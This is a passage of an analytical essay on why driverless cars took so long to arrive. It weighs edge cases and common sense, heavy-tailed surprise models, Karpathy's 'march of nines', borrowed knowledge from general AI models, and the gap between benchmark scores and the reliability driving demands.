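None of the five areas gets much snow, so neither the crash record nor the estimate for human drivers covers driving in it. Snow hides lane markings, lengthens stopping distances and narrows streets, and people follow each other's tracks instead of the painted lanes. A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that the World Model, the company's simulator, lets it explore situations its fleet has never observed and would help it expand to new environments. Denver, where the service opened in September 2026 with a few dozen cars, is about to have its first winter with driverless taxis.

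## What the cases show about generalisation

Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, yet they have driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. An explanation of the long delay has to account for both facts and for the earlier cases, which tested different abilities.

| Case | Competence tested | What failed | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide-wire roads, 1957–1975 | Keeping to a lane and a safe distance | Funding, and the step from test tracks to public roads | Nothing. The programmes ended |
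| Stanford Cart, 1968–1980 | Seeing a line or an obstacle | Vision in sun and shadow, on a very slow computer | Faster computers and learned vision, decades later |
| Long drives and races, 1995–2007 | Staying in lane, then sharing streets with other robots | Finding the lane in poor light, and judging what a stationary car would do next | Better sensors and years of engineering |
| Google and the bus, 2016 | Reading intentions | The prediction that the bus would yield | Treating large vehicles as less likely to yield |
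| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | Predicting a pedestrian's path | Tracking her when the label changed, and human supervision | Keeping the tracking history, allowing for jaywalkers, a second operator |
| Cruise in San Francisco, 2023 | Sensing context after a collision | Keeping track of a person under the car | An update that never ran in a driverless taxi service |
| Waymo's trouble with exceptions, 2025–2026 | Following rules with their exceptions | Ranking rules, recognising closures, and human help | Updates for some faults. Closed freeway lanes had no remedy at the end of November 2026 |
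| Waymo's taxi service, 2020–2026 | Everyday driving in several cities | Few injuries, but some blocked streets and broken rules | Maps, caution and remote assistance make up for some of the gaps |

The main problem for the Cart and the 1995 minivan was vision. In the later cases, the sensors usually detected the relevant object, but the software misjudged what the object was doing or how to respond. The closure signs in Phoenix are an exception. The repairs have also become narrower. Better cameras, computers and learning methods improved vision on every road, while Google's change for buses, Uber's for jaywalkers and Waymo's for school buses each addressed one kind of mistake. Engineers supplied the knowledge each time, so on Chollet's account these repairs are weak evidence of generalisation.

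The table probably makes the cars look worse than they are, because investigators write reports about failures and not about the times a car copes with something strange.

### Missing common sense

Gary Marcus blames the delay on edge cases. His argument, which several other sceptics share, has roughly three premises:

1. Driving keeps producing situations that nobody prepared the car for.
2. People get through them with common sense, which the software lacks.
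3. A car without common sense will therefore keep failing, however much data its makers collect.

In a 2016 interview that he reprinted in 2023, Marcus gave the example of a parade. A person who has seldom seen one notices the crowd and stops to wait. A car may not recognise the crowd as people, because it doesn't match what the software has learned about individual pedestrians. The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?* adds deer, floods and cars sliding on an icy hill, and points out that driving schools don't cover all of these either.

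In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* (2017), Rodney Brooks gave harder examples from the narrow one-way streets near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where one stopped vehicle blocks everybody behind it. A driver stuck there has to decide whether to honk. A gentle toot will usually move someone who is texting, but getting a plumber's van moved may take a loud one. Honking is useless if a delivery driver is inside a building, and unkind if somebody is helping a frail person out of a car. Taking the next side street makes sense behind a refuse lorry, which will stop again every few yards, but less so behind a delivery van, which probably won't. Brooks suspected people would end up wanting cars as intelligent as a human.

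The first premise is true, but it explains fewer of the failures than one might expect. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for, but jaywalkers, school buses and roadworks are all ordinary. Sullivan (2026), in *As AI enteres the real world*, writes of the freeway recall that "construction is hardly a rare condition of highway driving". Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, reports that Waymo's cars caused traffic jams lasting hours across the north side of San Francisco on 4 July 2026, as crowds arrived for the fireworks, although the holiday falls on the same date every year.

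Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, avoids this objection by redefining an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, whether or not people find it unusual. Ice-cream vans are an edge case if the engineers collected all their data in winter. He adds that, unless a part is defective, a car that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case. This makes the first premise impossible to refute, which is a weakness in an explanation.

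Koopman also describes a kind of edge case that the usual examples miss, in which every object is familiar and only the combination is new. Suppose a person stands at a junction with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is holding the pole up, she is probably a construction worker, and the car should stay where it is until she turns the sign round to "slow". A car could recognise the person, the pole and the sign in both cases and still respond wrongly.

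The second premise needs qualifying, because people don't always use the common sense they have. Google's test driver also expected the bus to yield, and several human drivers passed the stopped school bus in Austin while a Waymo was still waiting. People do seem to be better at noticing that something is odd. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down before he knew why. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash he couldn't see. A car could slow down for the dog without understanding leashes, but only if its software detected that something was wrong. Koopman says machine learning tends to be overconfident in such cases.

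The argument fails at its third premise, at least for injuries. Waymo (2026) had already reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers at 220 million driverless miles, and the reduction was the same at 271 million. A car that never speeds and has no drunk or texting driver can avoid most serious crashes without understanding parades. A lack of common sense more often leads to a blocked street or a broken rule than to an injury.

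A reader Brooks calls Brad made the best reply in the comments on Brooks's 2017 essay. Brad argued that companies would put every strange event into a simulator and test their cars on a thousand variants of it. Cars would avoid roads they couldn't handle and call a control centre when they got stuck. The number of troublesome situations would never reach zero, but it only had to get small enough, since people also fail in strange situations and society lets them drive. Brooks agreed, except about how long it would take, and said it might take thirty years in his own neighbourhood. Waymo's service now works much as Brad described. Brooks has since relaxed his definition and will count remotely assisted taxis towards his forecast for 50 American cities.

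Brad's reply relies on borrowing common sense from people, and Koopman lists four things that have to go right for that to work:

- The car has to realise that it needs help. A car that doesn't recognise roadworks has no reason to ask about them.
- The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened just before the call.
- The assistant needs enough time and control to act. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving.
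- The answer has to be right, since the car often has no way of checking it.

Other sceptics support the general argument but don't settle any of its premises. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has argued that common sense is the obstacle AI forecasters keep overlooking. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the automation expert Missy Cummings, links automotive AI to at least 25 deaths. Cummings had just worked at the American highway safety agency. Her count appears to include driver-assistance systems, which a person is supposed to supervise, so it doesn't measure how driverless cars handle surprises.

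### How heavy is the tail?

The dispute between Marcus and his critics depends partly on how many kinds of surprise occur on the roads and how rare each one is, and nobody has measured either. A simple model shows why these numbers matter. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once per 100 million miles.

1. A fleet meets a surprise of some kind every 100 million ÷ 1,000 = 100,000 miles.
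2. The chance of driving 100 million miles without meeting one particular kind is *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or about 37 per cent. After that distance, about 370 kinds remain unseen.
3. If engineers permanently fix every kind the first time it occurs, the fleet now meets a new one every 100,000 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 270,000 miles.

So 100 million miles of driving and about 630 successful repairs have cut the rate of surprises by less than a factor of three. At Waymo's February 2026 rate of four million miles a week, the fleet would still encounter about 15 new surprises a week, and a fleet five times as large would encounter about 74. The public could therefore hear about more incidents as the fleet grows, even while the software steadily improves.

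Koopman (2018) compares two worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and the company tests for a billion miles. In the first world there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The testers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the second there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The testers see only 1 per cent of them, and fixing those lengthens the gap between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

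Real roads presumably have both common surprises and rare ones. The last row of this table is an invented mixture of ten kinds of surprise that each occur once per million miles, 100 kinds that each occur once per 10 million, and so on up to 100,000 kinds that each occur once per 10 billion.

| Kinds of surprise | Miles between surprises at the start | After 100 million miles | After 1 billion miles |
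|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kinds, each once per 100 million miles | 100,000 | 270,000 | Probably none left |
| 100,000 kinds, each once per 100 billion miles (Koopman's second world) | 1 million | 1.001 million | 1.01 million |
| The mixture | 20,000 | 44,000 | 79,000 |

In the mixture, the first 100 million miles more than double the gap, and the next 900 million don't quite double it again. With a heavy tail, early progress is quick because the common surprises are eliminated first, so anyone who extrapolates from it will be too optimistic.

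The model's estimates are too pessimistic in some ways, because most surprises don't hurt anybody and a repair for one kind may also take care of similar kinds. They are too optimistic in others, because they rest on the assumption that every repair works, and Waymo's freeway update evidently didn't. Koopman cites a Wired report that a school district tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. The world also keeps producing new kinds of surprise.

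The model does show why generalisation is so valuable. If the software can handle nine out of ten kinds of surprise it has never encountered, the gap between failures immediately becomes ten times as long, however heavy the tail. In Koopman's second world, Waymo's fleet of February 2026 would have to drive for about 1,100 years to achieve the same improvement by repairs alone.

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that fixing problems as they come up cannot handle a long tail of rare situations. A reader suggests in the comments that a product becomes valuable once its reliability crosses some threshold. Waymo's history fits the reader's suggestion better. Its taxis were useful long before its engineers had dealt with every rare situation, because the service area and the remote staff meant the software did not have to handle many of them.

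### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described the delay differently to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). In about 2014, a friend at Google's car project gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the product was very close. He now says that such a demonstration proves only that something works 90 per cent of the time, which is the first "nine". The second nine is 99 per cent, the third is 99.9 per cent, and each takes the same amount of work. By his rough count, Tesla got through two or three nines in five years. A product that can injure people needs many nines, so getting from demonstration to product takes a long time.

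Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar distinction between capability and reliability. A system that does a task correctly nine times in ten is capable of it, but nobody can depend on it, and the methods that made it capable may not make it reliable.

The record strongly supports the claim that competence comes early. The 1995 minivan steered itself for 98.2 per cent of the way across America, 25 years before the public could take a driverless taxi in Phoenix. Driving also clearly needs many nines of reliability, each a tenfold cut in failures. The claim that each nine takes the same amount of work is more doubtful. A rough comparison of the minivan's takeovers with human drivers' accidents suggests that it needed to improve about 7,000-fold to match them, or a little under four more nines. At Tesla's pace, four nines would have taken between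 six and ten years, well short of the 25 that passed before the Phoenix taxis.

It took much longer than that, partly because nobody in the late 1990s was funding development at Tesla's pace. Engineers also changed the task, and moving from motorways to city streets set them back to a lower level of reliability. The reverse has happened to Waymo. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) notes that freeways were supposed to be the easiest roads for driverless cars and now seem to be the hardest. One likely reason is that a car that can't interpret a situation on a city street can usually stop and wait. Stopping is much more dangerous at 65 miles an hour, so caution makes up for less of the car's lack of understanding on a freeway.

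The number of miles needed to add a nine also depends on the tail. In the model with 1,000 equally rare surprises, every tenfold improvement takes another 230 million miles, so Karpathy is exactly right that each nine takes the same amount of work, if miles are a fair measure of work. In the mixture, the first tenfold improvement takes about 7 billion miles and the second takes 23 billion more. Karpathy was reporting an impression from one company, and computers and learning methods improved quickly during his years at Tesla. Each nine could have become harder while better tools kept the work feeling constant to the engineers.

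Karpathy's account is compatible with Marcus's. It describes how fast failures disappear, and a missing piece of common sense may be one cause of those that remain. But patient engineering will eventually be enough if Karpathy is right, whereas engineers need a different kind of system if Marcus is.

### Data and borrowed knowledge

Patel suggested a third possibility to Karpathy, that much of the decade was spent building robust perception and enough common sense to handle situations slightly outside the training data. On this view, general AI models now provide both, so a car with such a model wouldn't need special training to understand a person waving it down the road. Deploying AI in a new field might then be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

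The history fits the first part of this. Google's project began in 2009, before the modern boom in neural networks. Axios reports that the project first used many specialised models, such as one for finding pedestrians and another for detecting when a light turned green, and gradually moved to fewer, larger ones. Engineers starting today could skip much of that progression.

General models have also acquired much of what people mean by common sense, at least as measured by written tests. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, including some trick questions. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7 per cent. The SimpleBench team used to state on its site that these people beat every model tested, including Anthropic's Claude Fable at 81.9 per cent, but has since crossed out that claim.

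Spatial reasoning is closer to driving. In *FlowBench* (2026), people and models answered questions about how far apart things were and which was to the left. On real scenes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat people in every category. It answered 86 per cent of questions about distance thresholds correctly, compared with 71 per cent for people. On simulated scenes, people beat all the base models but also did badly, scoring only 25 per cent when picking the three closest objects. They usually went wrong by answering as if nothing had moved. The comparison is approximate because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

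Karpathy was not convinced that anyone gets generalisation without working for it. He said language models still have many gaps and nobody quite knows what they provide. Getting their knowledge into a car is also difficult. Patel himself pointed out that a car has to respond quickly, which limits the size of the model that drives it, and Waymo uses its vision-language model only for hints.

Thirumalai, the Waymo vice-president, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. According to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*, the company also calls the attempt to turn a driver-assistance system into a driverless one a "false summit". Koopman speculates that end-to-end training makes it easier to get sophisticated behaviour but harder to remove a bad habit the network has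 learned.

On the road, the evidence for borrowed knowledge is encouraging but indirect. Waymo's crash rate didn't rise sharply in new cities, Aurora's lorry steered round a burnt-out trailer unlike anything in its training, and a Waymo followed a police officer's hand signals until something hid the officer. But Waymo also has more money, more cars and more practice at opening cities than it used to, which could also explain its crash rate. No company has published a test that would separate these causes, such as running the same software with and without its general model and counting the mistakes each version makes.

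### Right once and right every time

General models also have a reliability problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

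Small error rates explain the drop because they compound. A model with a 97 per cent chance of answering correctly will get four independent questions in a row right about 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴), and sixteen only 61 per cent of the time. In every family, each of the top five models got at least one answer right, so they were evidently able to do the tasks but didn't do them every time. Narayanan and Kapoor are referring to this gap between capability and reliability.

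A driverless taxi service faces the consistent version of the test. If each ride included one judgement this difficult and the cars got 97 per cent right, a service giving half a million rides a week would make 15,000 mistakes a week. The errors are also discouraging for driving because 73 per cent of them involved visual perception, where more time to reason helped the models much less than it did with text.

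These scores don't carry over directly to cars, however. Kelly and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so they included an original question only if at least one of five models had already got it wrong and a wrong answer would look absurd. The models answered from still pictures and text, whereas a Waymo combines data from cameras, lidar and radar over time and has trained on driving. The category that covers basic physics and the persistence of hidden objects, knowledge Cruise's car could have used, contains only 16 questions. The exam shows that a model can have a skill and use it unreliably, but not how often that happens in traffic.

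### Money, computing power, law and roads

Most of the delay before about 2000 came from a lack of money and computing power rather than a lack of intelligence. The guide-wire roads were too expensive, and the Cart had almost no budget. Given Moravec's estimate of the computing power that vision requires, it is very unlikely that any program could have driven a car through a city with the computers of 1980.

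A lack of money is a much weaker explanation for the missed dates of the 2010s. According to Marcus, driverless cars had received more than $100 billion in funding by 2023. Cruise spent over $10 billion and closed. If funding had been the main obstacle, results should have tracked spending more closely.

The cost of running a service may still limit how fast it spreads. Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo's cars were not yet economical, because of the price and upkeep of the vehicles and the investment behind them. He also suspected that the company had moved the driver out of sight rather than removed the driver, though he admitted he didn't know the details. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis make a profit. He counts three groups of workers behind Waymo's cars. One answers passengers, another advises the software, and the third consists of gig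 workers who earn about $20 for a job such as closing a door a passenger left open.

The second crew seems fairly cheap. At an assumed $30 an hour each, the 70 or so agents on duty in February 2026 would cost about $353,000 a week, or 88 cents a ride. The other crews would add to this, but the cars themselves probably cost more. Waymo could therefore lose money even on a ride in which nobody helped the car.

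Law constrains self-driving cars, but legal limits often result from technical problems. Arizona's weak oversight let companies test freely, yet driverless taxis didn't open to the public until 2020. California barred Waymo from freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into roadworks. Some legal work takes time however well the cars drive. In 2017 Brooks asked how the police would direct an empty car and how a tow-truck driver could be sure it wouldn't start while he was underneath. California's rules on clearing emergency areas came nine years later.

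Cities could also have made the task easier. *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* discusses traffic lights that a camera can't read because the sun is behind them. A city that controls its lights from a central computer could tell the cars when they will change. The post suggests that better cameras may solve the problem anyway, since a good robotic car already knows where in the picture each light should be. Changing the road helps only where somebody has changed it, while a better car can use every road. Guide wires had the same limitation on a larger scale. Brooks predicted that a major city would set aside an area for driverless cars by 2031, but by mid-2026 he knew of no city that had considered it, except perhaps Singapore.

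The best objection to this explanation is that Waymo's recent trouble, including its cars driving between the cones, has come in places where it had money, powerful computers, permits and detailed maps.

### Was driving measuring the worst case all along?

Progress in AI looks quick and progress in self-driving cars looks slow partly because people score them differently. A typical benchmark scores a model on its average answer, or on its best answer in several tries. People judge a driver by rare failures, because almost every mile of driving is uneventful. Kelly and colleagues call the first kind of measure the ceiling and the second the floor. Self-driving cars were already impressive on a ceiling measure in 1995.

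It is a slight exaggeration to say that self-driving cars are judged by their worst case. Waymo's crash comparison is an average over 271 million miles, and a car can do well on it even if it makes an absurd mistake once a month. Regulators come closer to judging by the worst case, since they have opened investigations into incidents that hurt nobody. The early robots did poorly by any measure, colliding with each other at least once every 330 miles in the Urban Challenge.

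If driving was the first large test of the floor, its history should be a better guide to some fields than to others, depending largely on whether anybody can catch a mistake before it does harm. A car gets one attempt at each junction. In mathematics, a computer can check a finished proof, so a system that succeeds one time in ten can keep trying. In 44 independent attempts, it will produce at least one correct proof about 99 per cent of the time, and the failures use only computing time. This helps explain how the same generation of models could miscount coffee mugs and also produce the computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Kelly and colleagues mention.

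Marcus expects medicine and household robots to repeat the experience of driverless cars. That seems likely for robots, since they also act in a cluttered world and can hurt people, but a diagnosis can often wait for a doctor to review it. Karpathy compares serious software to self-driving cars, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people, but he exempts casual programming, where failures hardly matter. Patel objected that companies can deploy software much more quickly, because copying a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed, saying that working with bits is "a million times easier" than working with anything physical.

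The drawback of fast copying is that every copy can fail in the same situation. Five Waymos missed the same closure in Phoenix on one day, and a single power cut produced more questions than the remote staff could answer. If thousands of companies use copies of one model to write code or approve payments, a situation that causes one copy to fail may cause them all to fail before anyone can write a fix.
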